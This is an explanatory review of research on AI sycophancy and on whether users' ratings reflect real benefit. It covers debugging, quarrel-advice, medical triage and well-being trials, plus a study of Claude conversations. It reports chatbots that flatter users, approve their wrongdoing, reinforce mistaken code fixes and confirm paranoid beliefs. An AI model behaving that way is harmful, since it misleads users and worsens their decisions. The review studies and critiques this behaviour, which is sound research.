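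| | Objective | Baseline | Mildly sycophantic | Strongly sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions right, no pressure | 53% | 54% | 54% | 54% |
| Right after pressure from a user | 82% | 60% | 45% | 9% |
| Took both sides of the same quarrel | 19% | 25% | 41% | 63% |
| Satisfaction compared with objective (5-point scale) | – | +0.64 | +0.47 | +0.52 |
| Discussions that changed the user's opinion | 36% | 38% | 36% | 39% |
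| Discussions that left the user less confident | 14% | 4% | 7% | 10% |
| Improvement in users' emails (0 to 5 scale) | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.24 |

The satisfaction ratings come from 200 Americans who each discussed three policy questions, such as whether governments should ban single-use plastics, with one version of the assistant. The objective version received the lowest ratings, by the margins in the table, which take account of participants' initial views. It also scored lower than the baseline on trust (3.73 out of 5 compared with 4.26) and lowest of all the versions on how respectfully participants felt it treated their views.

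Making the model more sycophantic did not raise its ratings above the baseline. The baseline model may already have been agreeable enough, since it endorsed users' stated views 72% to 80% of the time in tests where a neutral model would do so about half the time.

To measure the effect on people's work, Naveed and Fain had 198 other participants write two emails, one about a wrong delivery and one about noisy neighbours, and revise them with feedback from one of the four versions. The emails improved by 0.3 points on average, and their final quality did not reliably differ between versions, so the study doesn't show that people preferred the assistants that helped them less. The objective version could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.13 points worse than the baseline to 0.18 points better, and 0.18 points is over half the average gain. Most participants described their English as advanced,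 so many of the emails may have had little room to improve.

The satisfaction ratings and the emails came from different people doing different tasks, and neither task did much to test the objective version's main strength, which was staying accurate under pressure. A question about plastics has no answer key, and someone complaining about headphones is unlikely to keep insisting on a false claim. So users liked the objective version less, but there is no evidence that it improved their work more.

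It is also unclear what people disliked about the objective version. It was instructed to correct mistakes, but also to be brief and "skip unnecessary praise and filler". People might also have rated a curt assistant lower even if it agreed with everything. The objective version more often left people less confident, which may be a sensible reaction to good counterarguments on a contested question. But the evidence for this difference was borderline, and nobody knows whether these participants had been too confident before.

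### Advice about quarrels

In the best-known study of sycophancy, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined assistants' advice about people's behaviour towards others. They first measured how often 11 models approved of what users said they had done, as a share of the replies that clearly approved or disapproved. The models included versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini that are now old.

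The models approved far more often than people did when answering the same general requests for advice. People approved 39% of the time. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts where the forum had blamed the poster, and the models took the poster's side in 51% of them. When users described potentially harmful acts, such as lying about having sent documents or copying a supervisor's signature, the models approved 47% of the time.

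This approval can be hard to notice because it is seldom explicit. Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* describes a user who had pretended to be unemployed for two years and asked whether it was wrong to deceive a girlfriend this way. The model's reply called the behaviour "unconventional" and attributed it to "a genuine desire" to understand the relationship.

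Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined being in a quarrel for which Reddit users had blamed the person who posted about it, then read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, 800 people chatted with an approving or disapproving chatbot about a real conflict from their past. The table shows how much higher or lower people's answers were after approving advice than after disapproving advice, on scales of about seven points.

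| | Imagined quarrel, first experiment | Imagined quarrel, second experiment | Own quarrel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willing to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated the advice as good | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trusted the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Would use the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

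People who received approval were more certain that they were right and less willing to apologise or change their behaviour. They also thought the advice was better. When participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 50% of those who had received approval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

Knowing that advice came from an AI did not protect people from its influence. In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply. Those participants rated it more highly, but it influenced them no more than the same reply labelled as AI. People also did not seem to recognise the bias. According to Stanford University, participants called the approving AI objective as often as the disapproving one.

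### Did people decide worse?

Feeling in the right and not wanting to apologise are bad outcomes only for someone who was in the wrong. In the imagined quarrels, the forum's verdict is the test of who was wrong, and approving advice moved people away from that verdict. The verdict is only the opinion of one online community, although Cheng and colleagues got similar results when they used other online workers' judgements to measure how sycophantic the models were.

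The real conflicts have no such standard. The researchers asked for ambiguous situations, like leaving someone out or interfering in someone else's business, and nobody judged who had been at fault. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in a preprint of the same study, report the instructions for the two chatbots. One had to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other as the opposite. If a woman had ended a friendship because the friend kept borrowing money and never repaid it, the second chatbot would still have told her she was wrong, though apologizing would not obviously be a better decision.

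The experiments also had no group that received neutral advice or none at all. The one-point difference in how right people felt about their own quarrels could mean that approval raised the feeling, disapproval lowered it, or both. Cheng and colleagues say that people often took "neutral" replies as approval, which makes a neutral comparison hard to design, but a group without advice would have helped. The experiments measured what people intended just after reading or chatting, not whether anyone later apologised or the relationship recovered.

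Even so, the live experiment reveals a problem regardless of who was right. The researchers fixed each chatbot's verdict before the conversation began, so the verdict contained no information about the quarrel, and participants who became more certain after hearing it had no good reason to. For the same reason, the difference in ratings can't reflect one chatbot's better judgement of who was at fault. People may have valued other things in the conversation, but on average they rated the chatbot that took their side higher.

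Measuring sycophancy also requires a standard of comparison. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter to *Science*, the biologist Meng accepted that the experiments showed a causal effect but questioned parts of the method and interpretation. In their response, Cheng and colleagues agreed that no single group of people is a perfect comparison, because users treat AI as an adviser, an editor, an assistant or a neutral outsider, and expect different amounts of agreement from each. They had compared the models with strangers who had no stake in the quarrel, while close friends might have been more supportive or blunter.

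Agreement can also change people's political views, where there is no answer key to judge the result. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) summarises experiments by Rathje and colleagues in which talking to sycophantic AI made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. A more extreme view isn't necessarily worse, but participants also rated themselves as more intelligent and more empathetic afterwards, and a short chat about politics is very unlikely to have made them so. These effects came from chatbots designed to be agreeable. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) report in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* that standard models had no effect on political attitudes in the same research.

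### A chatbot that confirmed beginners' mistakes

Technical problems allow a clearer test because someone can check the work. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 students new to machine learning to repair two programs, each containing four planted errors. One program predicted incomes and the other predicted wine quality. The students first wrote down what they thought was wrong, then had 10 to 15 minutes to fix the program with a chatbot's help. Each student used a sycophantic chatbot for one program and a less sycophantic one for the other.

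Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1. A separate model, which was given the planted errors, flagged the student's mistaken ideas for both chatbots. The less sycophantic chatbot tended to correct these ideas, while the other was instructed to support them. For example, if a student wrongly believed that a program was too simple, the sycophantic chatbot might agree and supply code to make it more complex.

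Students achieved 49% of the possible improvement in the program's score with the less sycophantic chatbot, but only 5% with the sycophantic one, a result not reliably better than leaving the program alone. They asked mistaken questions at similar rates with both chatbots and relied on them to a similar extent, but with the sycophantic one they spent more of their time following bad advice. One student who got stuck this way explained, "when I don't know, I just follow the chatbot".

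Yet students' ratings showed no clear difference between the two chatbots in helpfulness, reliability or enjoyment. With only 24 people, the experiment could have missed a modest difference. But when interviewers asked the students to compare the chatbots, half noticed no difference, and only seven described a difference related to agreement.

Students' answers to one other question did match the results. They agreed more strongly that the program had improved when they had used the less sycophantic chatbot, and they could see the program's scores as they worked. But many of them didn't connect a poor result with the chatbot. One student blamed their own uninformed questions, and another assumed that the sycophantic chatbot had offered no alternatives because they hadn't asked for any. Feedback about results may therefore do less to make ratings of an assistant more accurate when users had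 a large part in the work and can blame themselves.

The gap between 49% and 5% probably overstates the effect in ordinary use. Few assistants have access to a list of the errors in a user's program, and the researchers encouraged students to start from their own guesses instead of asking what was wrong. In pilot tests, the two chatbots behaved much alike when students asked open questions. This suggests that users can easily reduce the risk by asking an assistant for its view before offering their own.

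### An agreeable assistant that still improved decisions

Unlike these experiments, Conlon and Schwardmann's compared a sycophantic assistant with no assistant. It involved 1,510 people and 30 kinds of decision. Some decisions had a correct answer, such as estimating a tax bill or forecasting a company's earnings. Others depended on people's preferences, such as how much money to share with a stranger. Each participant made ten of these decisions. They first said which way they were leaning, and then either decided alone, talked to an ordinary chatbot for a few minutes, or talked to one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning.

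The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic by the study's measures. It flattered people, and 62% of the considerations it raised supported the choice they were already leaning towards, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic version. Of 249 researchers who predicted the ordinary chatbot's effect, 82% expected it to push people further towards that choice.

The ordinary chatbot brought people with opposing leanings closer together by about 0.22 standard deviations. On questions with a correct answer, it reduced their errors by 0.12 standard deviations. The more sycophantic chatbot did not reliably change how far apart people were. It also reduced errors less than the ordinary one did, although this difference was not always statistically reliable.

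Conlon and Schwardmann think the ordinary chatbot helped because it still mentioned things people had overlooked. Most of its points favoured the user's leaning, but more than a third did not, and an unfamiliar objection may influence a user more than another familiar argument in favour. Users may also discount flattery once they expect it.

People also found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and were slightly less inclined to use it again. A company choosing between the two by these ratings would have picked the one that seemed to help more. It might have chosen wrongly if it had gone by users' certainty, which the more sycophantic chatbot increased more.

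These results seem to contradict those of Cheng and colleagues, but that study compared an approving chatbot with one that condemned the user, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared an agreeable chatbot with an even more agreeable one. The decisions in Conlon and Schwardmann's study were also mostly impersonal, and someone who learns that they have misjudged a tax bill may feel less hurt than someone who learns that they have treated a friend badly. Together with the ratings that Naveed and Fain collected, the two studies suggest that people dislike an assistant that often disagrees with them, but that making an ordinary one more agreeable does not raise their approval and may lower it.

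### A good result or an assistant that agrees

When people can see how a decision turned out, the result can matter more to them than whether the system agreed with them. Musicò, Fraboni and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Satisfaction in human-DSS interaction is interactively modulated by broad DSS representations*, using simulated decision support systems (DSSs), programs that recommend a choice. Their 101 participants worked through 40 short scenarios with four systems. One scenario had them choose shoes for a hot day of sightseeing in Rome when the forecast mentioned a possible storm. In each scenario, they made a choice, saw the system's choice, learned what happened, and rated their satisfaction with the result from 0 to 100.

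The outcome affected participants' satisfaction more than the system's agreement did. Average satisfaction was 80 after a good outcome (staying dry) and 37 after a bad one (getting soaked). It was 69 when the system had agreed with the participant and 48 when it had disagreed. The two effects did not depend on each other, so adding them gives an estimated score of about 69 for a good outcome after disagreement and about 47 for a bad outcome after agreement.

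A system's earlier behaviour also mattered, though much less. Disagreement lowered satisfaction by about four points more when it came from a system that usually agreed. When a system disagreed and the outcome was good, people were eight points more satisfied if that system usually did well. So disagreement may lower satisfaction less when it comes from an assistant with a good record, provided that users can see the record.

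The experiment probably exaggerates how much outcomes matter and how much people dislike disagreement. Participants learned the outcome within moments, which seldom happens with advice about a career or a marriage. In the scenarios that counted, the system's choice always prevailed when it disagreed with the participant, whereas an ordinary chatbot leaves the decision to the user. Participants may therefore have minded losing control as much as hearing another opinion.

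Satisfaction with an outcome also differs from a judgement of the decision that led to it. The researchers scripted the results, so either pair of shoes could turn out well or badly. Someone who wears canvas shoes despite a storm warning and stays dry has been lucky, and a rating based on that one day would reward bad advice. Luck tends to even out over many decisions, but a user who rates an assistant after each conversation sees only one result at a time.

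### What warmth is worth

An assistant's warmth can be valuable to people even if it doesn't improve their decisions. A man who writes to a chatbot the night after his father's funeral may want company more than advice, and if he feels comforted, his high rating accurately reflects that he got what he wanted. Encouragement can also help people work. Two students in the experiment by Bo and colleagues said a friendly tone made them feel encouraged to ask questions. Conlon and Schwardmann cite research on persuasion in which some flattery and validation made people more open to another view, so a little of both might help an assistant correct users.

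Warmth and agreement are separate, however. In their first experiment with imagined quarrels, Cheng and colleagues wrote each reply in both a warm, personal style and a neutral, machine-like one. The style made no reliable difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, but the reply's approval of their behaviour did. Conlon and Schwardmann similarly found that a chatbot's effect on people's choices was better predicted by the share of its arguments that supported their leaning than by its flattery. An assistant might therefore be able to keep a kind tone and still tell people they are wrong.

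Agreement also does not always earn trust. Several students in the debugging experiment had learned to treat an eager tone as a warning sign, and one said that "the agreement makes me take things with a grain of salt". Naveed and Fain cite three other studies in which greater agreement did not always bring more trust or better results. In one of these, by Sun and Wang, agreement raised trust when it came without flattery, according to Conlon and Schwardmann.

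Most of these comparisons don't include an assistant that is warm but also willing to disagree. Naveed and Fain's objective version was brisk as well as accurate, so its low ratings don't show how people would have received the same corrections from a friendlier assistant. Naveed and Fain suggest that future experiments vary accuracy, agreement and style within the same conversations. If a warm assistant that corrected people's mistakes earned ratings as high as an agreeable one, developers could improve the advice without losing approval. Lower ratings would suggest that people mind the correction itself.

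## Personal and medical advice: what trials with a control group found

Most experiments on agreeable assistants ended soon after the conversation. They recorded what people thought of the advice and what they intended to do, but couldn't measure whether advice about a job or an illness helped them later. A few trials with a control group have either followed up with people days or weeks afterwards or tested them on medical cases where doctors had agreed on the answer.

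### Advice that people followed and said had helped

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these trials, which the researchers ran for the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. In July 2025 they recruited 2,302 adults who broadly matched the UK population. Each participant chose to discuss health, careers or relationships, answered questions about their situation, and filled in questionnaires about their mood and well-being.

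The researchers then randomly assigned people to nine conditions. In eight of them, participants discussed a personal problem with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. These covered every combination of three settings: whether the model had extra safety instructions, whether it was instructed to suggest specific steps, and whether it was given the participant's personal details and earlier answers. In the ninth, the control condition, participants talked to GPT-4o about a hobby or interest for the same length of time. Everyone repeated the questionnaires straight after the conversation. About 95% returned two to three weeks later, completed the questionnaires again and reported whether they had followed the chatbot's advice.

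The chatbot also gave advice about hobbies, so both groups could answer "Did the advice you followed make you feel better?" The last row of the table uses a combined score from ten questionnaires, so its numbers are meaningful only relative to each other.

| | Discussed a personal problem | Discussed a hobby |
|---|---|---|
| Said they had followed the advice | 75.6% | 59.5% |
| How much higher followers rated the value of the advice than non-followers did (5-point scale) | 1.00 | 0.98 |
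| How much more followers' well-being had improved than non-followers' by the follow-up | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Three quarters of the people who discussed a problem acted on the AI's advice, and those who did valued it more and felt better (first column). This isn't good evidence for the advice, because people who had followed a suggestion about a hobby reported much the same (second column). On average, the two groups found the advice equally helpful. People who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than the hobby group right after the conversation, but this difference had disappeared by the follow-up.

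Suppose a man talks to a chatbot for 20 minutes about dreading work. It suggests talking to his manager, and he does. Two weeks later a difficult project has ended, he feels better, and he says the advice helped. He may be right, but he might have felt just as good if he had spent the 20 minutes discussing a hobby. He can't compare the two, so when he rates the advice, he also credits it with whatever else improved in the meantime.

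The gap between followers and non-followers is also hard to interpret because people chose whether to follow the advice. Luettgau and colleagues point out that someone who is ready to make changes may be more likely both to take advice and to feel better. Some participants may have reported what they thought the researchers hoped to hear. The wording of the question probably also contributed to the gap, since people who had not followed any advice had no advice to credit.

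A rough calculation from these figures gives evidence against a benefit specific to personal advice, but not against a benefit from acting on suggestions in general. If following personal advice had raised well-being by 0.11 and following hobby advice had done nothing, the 76% who followed personal advice would have raised their whole group's average about 0.08 above the hobby group's. The measured difference was −0.02 (95% interval −0.07 to 0.04), so this is unlikely. But if following advice of any kind had raised well-being by 0.11, the personal advice group would have come out less than 0.02 ahead, because the share who followed the advice was only 16 percentage points higher than in the hobby group. The trial could not have detected so small a difference.

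This result also doesn't show that talking to the chatbot was useless, because every group had a conversation. Well-being after two or three weeks is a crude measure of whether a decision was good. Someone who takes good advice to see a doctor about a lump, or to end a bad relationship, may well feel worse for a while.

The ratings people gave straight after the conversation were weak predictors of what they would do. People were more likely to follow the advice if they said they intended to or found it surprising. Once the researchers accounted for these answers, ratings of how valuable, concrete or safe the advice was did not clearly predict whether people followed it. In an exploratory analysis, people followed advice more often when the chatbot had flattered them. This is a correlation, but it fits the finding by Cheng and colleagues that approving advice can change what people intend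 to do in a quarrel.

More than 60% of people also followed advice with serious consequences, about the same proportion as for advice with minor ones. This is less worrying because a filter replaced harmful chatbot messages before participants saw them, and a later review judged only 0.09% of all messages potentially harmful. Depression or anxiety became noticeably worse for about 6% to 8% of people in every condition.

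### What personalisation changed

Of the three settings, only access to personal information reliably affected how many people followed the advice (77.7% with it, 73.6% without). People who used the personalised versions also had slightly higher well-being at the follow-up, by 0.05 on the combined score, but they were no better off than people who discussed hobbies. Luettgau and colleagues think personalisation probably offset some of the discomfort of discussing a problem, rather than adding a benefit of its own.

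Average ratings of the advice did not differ between the personalised and unpersonalised versions, so a company that looked only at average scores would not have identified the version that did slightly more good. The gap in ratings between people who followed the advice and those who did not was a little larger with personalisation (1.09 points compared with 0.90).

Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, studied personalisation over a longer period by having 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. One group used an ordinary chatbot that kept nothing from one day to the next. A second group's chatbot received summaries of their earlier conversations, and a third group's had a profile based on a long questionnaire.

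Ratings of the chatbot's usefulness and competence each rose by about 0.14 points a day, at much the same rate in all three groups. The ordinary chatbot couldn't have learned about its users, so that can't explain the rise. People may have learned to ask better questions, become used to the chatbot or preferred the later topics. The study had no group without AI and did not measure the quality of the advice, so it can't show whether the higher ratings were deserved. A company that adds a feature and compares ratings before and after could therefore mistake the effect of practice for the effect of the feature. To separate the two, it would need a group still using the old version.

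At first, people were less inclined to take advice from the personalised chatbots than from the ordinary one, although the gap narrowed over the week. In the earlier trial, personalisation made people follow advice slightly more often, but Luettgau and colleagues asked people weeks later what they had done, while Akbulut and colleagues asked about the advice after each session. The initial reluctance may not have been a reaction to the use of personal information, because on the first day the chatbot with a memory had nothing stored about them yet, only instructions to personalise its replies.

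By the end of the five days, people who had used the ordinary chatbot or the one with a memory felt less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. If that lasted, it could affect their later decisions, but asking people how useful the chatbot was would not reveal it.

### A medical trial in which the chatbots knew more than their users learned

Medical questions test decisions more directly, because doctors can agree on the right answer in advance. They are also a common use of AI. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of medical advice from chatbots, cites a poll in which 32% of American adults had used chatbots for health information in the past year. Of those users, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a professional.

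In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested how well chatbots help people decide what care to seek. Three doctors wrote ten cases, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema, and agreed on the right level of care for each. Another four doctors listed the conditions that might explain each case. The researchers then asked 1,298 people in the UK to imagine themselves in one or two of these situations. Participants chose one of five options, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered.

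Some participants, chosen at random, used one of three chatbots. The rest could use anything they would normally use at home, and most used a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. The researchers also gave the full cases directly to the three models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model named a relevant condition when given the full case | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% | – |
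| Model named one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% | – |
| Average number of relevant conditions in participants' answers (95% interval) | 0.42–0.54 | 0.39–0.50 | 0.34–0.43 | 0.55–0.67 |
| Model chose the right level of care when given the full case | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% | – |
| Participants' willingness to recommend chatbots for medical use, compared with the control group | Higher | No clear difference | No clear difference | – |

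On their own, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average, while people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. If a third of the chatbot users named a relevant condition, about 47% of the control group did. All the groups chose the right level of care about equally often, in 43% of cases overall, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

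Much of the models' knowledge was lost in two steps. First, people often left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the opening message gave only part of the necessary information. Two people described much the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain, but only one mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. The chatbot told that person to get emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

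Second, people often failed to pick out the right suggestion when they got one. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.3 in their answers, of which 39% were relevant, so their choices were only slightly better than picking at random from the chatbots' suggestions. One participant explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

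Participants' opinions are mixed evidence on whether satisfaction tracked improvement. GPT-4o users were more willing than the control group to recommend chatbots for medical purposes, although they named fewer relevant conditions and chose the right care no more often. The other two chatbots did not raise people's opinions in this way. GPT-4o users also named a larger number of relevant conditions than the other two chatbot groups, although the lead over Llama 3 could be chance. Participants' recommendations may therefore have correctly indicated which of the three chatbots was best but been misleading about whether any of them beat a web search.

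This comparison is limited because the control group had not used a chatbot in the trial, so their answers reflected what they already thought of chatbots in general. A person might also recommend GPT-4o because it was quick and easy to understand, without believing it had improved the answer.

Confidence was a better guide, since people were more confident on average when they had chosen the right level of care than the wrong one. GPT-4o's users were also about as confident in this choice as the control group, which was reasonable because they chose about equally well.

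### Would newer models change the result?

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and current models are far more capable. But even the older models usually identified the condition when given all the facts, so more medical knowledge alone would not have solved the problem. A newer model could still help if it prompted people for missing symptoms and gave them one clear recommendation instead of several possibilities.

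*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026), which cites this trial as evidence, calls part of the problem the "preformulation gap". Tests of medical AI usually give the model a well-organised case, whereas a real patient may start with a vague complaint. Testing with simulated patients doesn't seem to close this gap. When Bean and colleagues had a language model play the patient, it named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than real people did. The cases the simulated patients found hard were also not reliably the ones real people found hard.

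A more recent trial, *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), tested what happens when a chatbot guides the conversation. It studied 802 American adults who wanted to prepare for a doctor's appointment. The researchers work at Google, and both chatbots they compared ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model. One had only basic instructions. The other, which came in a standard and a concise version, asked about the patient's situation, explained what might happen at the appointment and helped draw up a list of questions.

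Patients were more satisfied with the guided chatbot than with the basic one (74% compared with 62%) and felt better prepared (74% compared with 57%). Three doctors who didn't know how the study worked reviewed a sample of completed conversations. They judged 67% of the guided conversations to be comprehensive at every step, compared with 51% of the basic ones, and found no reliable difference in safety. Patients and doctors therefore both favored the guided chatbot.

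Yet patients' ratings of individual conversations had no significant correlation with the doctors' ratings of the same conversations. Both findings can hold because whether patients prefer the better chatbot is a separate question from whether they give better conversations higher ratings. If patients' ratings were unrelated to quality among conversations with the same chatbot, the differences between the two chatbots would produce a correlation of only about 0.02 across all the conversations. A developer could therefore have used patients' ratings to choose a chatbot, but not to find the conversations that had gone badly.

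Tan and colleagues were looking for correlations above 0.30, so a weaker link could still exist. A comparison of only two chatbots is also little evidence that users usually rate the better one higher. The doctors judged the quality of the chatbot's work, not whether the appointment went better. Only 59 people reported two weeks later that they had seen a clinician, too few to show whether the guided chatbot had made a difference. The trial had no group that prepared without AI.

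Patients may struggle to rate medical answers because they can't check them. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five doctors saw clear differences between the answers of three AI models, while ten people without medical training rated all three about equally well. For one model, the laypeople found answers harder to understand when the doctors rated them more accurate and complete. For another, they put more trust in the more accurate answers. With so few raters, these differences could easily be due to who happened to take part.

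However, patients can both feel helped and choose better care. In a summary for the medical news site 2 Minute Medicine, Cheng (2026) describes research by Cotte and colleagues on an AI platform that assesses symptoms. After using it, patients were less uncertain and used health services more appropriately. Use of health services is closer to the outcome that matters than a doctor's opinion of a conversation, because it includes the care people sought. The platform's contribution to the change depends on what similar patients would have done without it.

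### A breakup chatbot that people liked and felt better after using

In some trials, people liked an AI tool and ended up better off than a control group. Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné (2026), in *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?*, tested *overit*, a chatbot running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 254 adults who had been through a breakup, on average about a year and a half earlier. In a conversation of about 20 minutes, the chatbot asked what had happened, looked for a painful belief such as "I'm not good enough", questioned the evidence for it and helped the user consider other explanations. The control group only filled in questionnaires in the same app.

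A week later, distress had fallen by 9.2 points among chatbot users and by 3.7 points in the control group, from a starting level of about 35. If these changes are roughly normally distributed, a random user would have improved more than a random member of the control group about 69% of the time. Users also gave the app a higher recommendation score (7.92 out of 10, compared with 5.80).

After about a month the benefit was smaller, because the control group had continued to recover. Distress was then 9.8 points below its starting level among users and 7.3 points below in the control group, so a randomly chosen user would have improved more than a randomly chosen member of the control group about 57% of the time. The chatbot may have mainly sped up a recovery that would have happened anyway. A user who felt much better after a month could easily credit the chatbot with the whole improvement,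 even though the control group improved by most of that amount without it.

The two recommendation scores can't be compared fairly because one group rated a conversation and the other rated a set of questionnaires. Almost any responsive chatbot might have scored higher than the questionnaires. The scores also don't show whether the people who liked *overit* most improved most, or whether people would have liked a less useful chatbot just as much. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, the apparent benefit of personal advice disappeared when the control group also had a conversation. A similar control group here would have shown how much of the benefit came from questioning people's beliefs and how much came from just having a conversation.

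Still, users gave these favourable ratings to a chatbot that was meant to challenge them. Menzel and colleagues designed it partly to avoid language models' tendency to validate whatever a distressed person says. Some users found its directness uncomfortable and others valued it, but on average they rated it as supportive. So people don't necessarily dislike an assistant that questions them, at least when they have come for help with a painful belief and it treats them kindly.

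About a third of participants did not complete the one-week questionnaire. The proportion was similar in both groups, but if people who disliked the chatbot or felt no better were more likely to drop out, the results would look too good. The app also showed users, but not the control group, their distress score as a "recovery score", which may have affected their later answers.

### A well-being app with modest benefits

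Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, report a longer trial of Flourish, an app that combines an AI chatbot with activities such as breathing exercises and writing down good things that have happened. In autumn 2024, they randomly gave about half of 486 American students access to the app for six weeks and asked them to use it at least twice a week. The others had only the support their colleges already offered.

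By the sixth week, students with the app reported more positive feelings than the control group, by 0.33 standard deviations. This means a random student with the app would report more positive feelings than a random student without it about 59% of the time. Students with the app also reported slightly greater gains in resilience and in their sense of belonging, and a larger drop in loneliness. Their scores for mindfulness and on a broad index of well-being held steady, while the control group's declined. The app made no reliable difference to depression, anxiety, stress or negative feelings.

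The evidence that students liked the app is weaker. When the researchers asked what using it had been like, 58% mentioned improved well-being unprompted, and 22% credited the chatbot with helping. These comments broadly agree with the measured gains. But the control group had no app to comment on, and the hobby group in the British trial shows that people can credit advice with making them feel better even when it helps no more than an unrelated conversation. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes Flourish, and a third advises it and holds shares.

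Both trials relied on participants' own reports to measure benefit as well as approval. People who enjoyed a conversation or felt grateful for it may describe their mood more favourably, which would make approval and benefit seem more closely related than they are. Self-report is a reasonable way to measure distress, since nobody else can feel it, but it doesn't show what people did. A man who feels calmer after talking about a breakup may stop sending late-night messages to his former partner, or may send them with more confidence. Neither trial measured decisions like these.

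## Thumbs ratings in real conversations: approval before and after acting

Unlike people in a trial, who rate an assistant because researchers ask them to, users of a commercial chatbot rate it when they choose, usually by clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They may also be making a real decision about a job, a partner or an illness. The company collects many of these *thumbs ratings* but seldom learns what the user did next. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) partly addresses this gap by studying conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, in which some users mentioned what they had done and how they felt about it. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic.

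The study measured how common certain problems were in 1.5 million ordinary conversations from one week in December 2025. To learn what users thought, it used about 564,000 conversations that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Frequencies in one set can't be assumed to hold in the other, because people may be more likely to rate a conversation that went very well or very badly.

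### What the researchers were looking for

Sharma and colleagues call someone *disempowered* in a situation if their beliefs about it are wrong, their value judgements don't reflect what they really value, or their actions don't fit their values. Researchers can rarely tell from a transcript what a person really values, so the study mostly measured *disempowerment potential*, or whether a conversation could have one of these effects. Sharma and colleagues compare this to the position of a doctor, who may do no harm but could, because the doctor controls a patient's access to medicine and much of what the patient knows about an illness.

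The potential takes three forms. Claude may distort a user's beliefs, for example by confirming that common symptoms mean a rare disease. A user may delegate a value judgement, for example by asking whether a partner's behaviour is acceptable and adopting Claude's verdict that the partner is "toxic". A user may also delegate an action that depends on personal values. Some users asked what to text a romantic interest, and Claude wrote the message and told them to wait three or four hours before replying.

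A small model discarded conversations that had little to do with these problems, such as most coding help, and Claude Opus 4.5 graded the rest from "none" to "severe". Anthropic estimates that about 1 in 1,300 conversations were severe for distorted beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. In some of the severe cases, users believed that people were spying on them, and Claude replied with words like "CONFIRMED" and treated technical glitches as evidence.

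Moderate cases were more common. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

### How users rated these conversations

Users gave a thumbs-up to 79.8% of all rated conversations, and to a larger share of those with moderate or severe potential, whichever form it took. The researchers found the same pattern across subjects, so the difference isn't just due to people rating relationship advice more generously than help with code.

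They also looked for signs that the potential had become real. In the ordinary conversations, some users had sent a message that Claude drafted and then wrote things like "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". Others had come to believe something false and told Claude "you've opened my eyes". The table shows how users rated such conversations.

| | Moderate or severe potential, ordinary conversations | Thumbs-up share with moderate or severe potential, rated conversations | Thumbs-up share with signs that it had become real, rated conversations |
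|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | 1 in 210 | Above average | Above average |
| Delegated value judgements | 1 in 190 | Above average | Well below average |
| Delegated actions | 1 in 110 | Above average | Well below average |

The paper's text gives the direction of these differences but not their size. Because the average is near 80%, the ratings in the first two columns can be at most about 20 percentage points above it.

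Part of the higher approval may come from timing. The thumbs-up share for all conversations rose from 73% in December 2024 to 84% in October 2025. Conversations with disempowerment potential also became more common, especially from about June 2025, so they were more likely to come from months when ratings were higher overall. The researchers compared them with the average for the whole period. Timing could account for at most about four points of the difference, because the best month was only about four points above that average.

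### Harm that users notice and harm that they don't

Suppose a woman sends her sister a message that Claude wrote, and the sister stops speaking to her. The woman returns to the conversation, says she regrets sending it, and clicks thumbs-down. Suppose also that a man suspects a colleague of spying on him, and Claude agrees. He confronts the colleague, who denies it. He takes the denial as further proof and clicks thumbs-up, unaware that he is worse off too.

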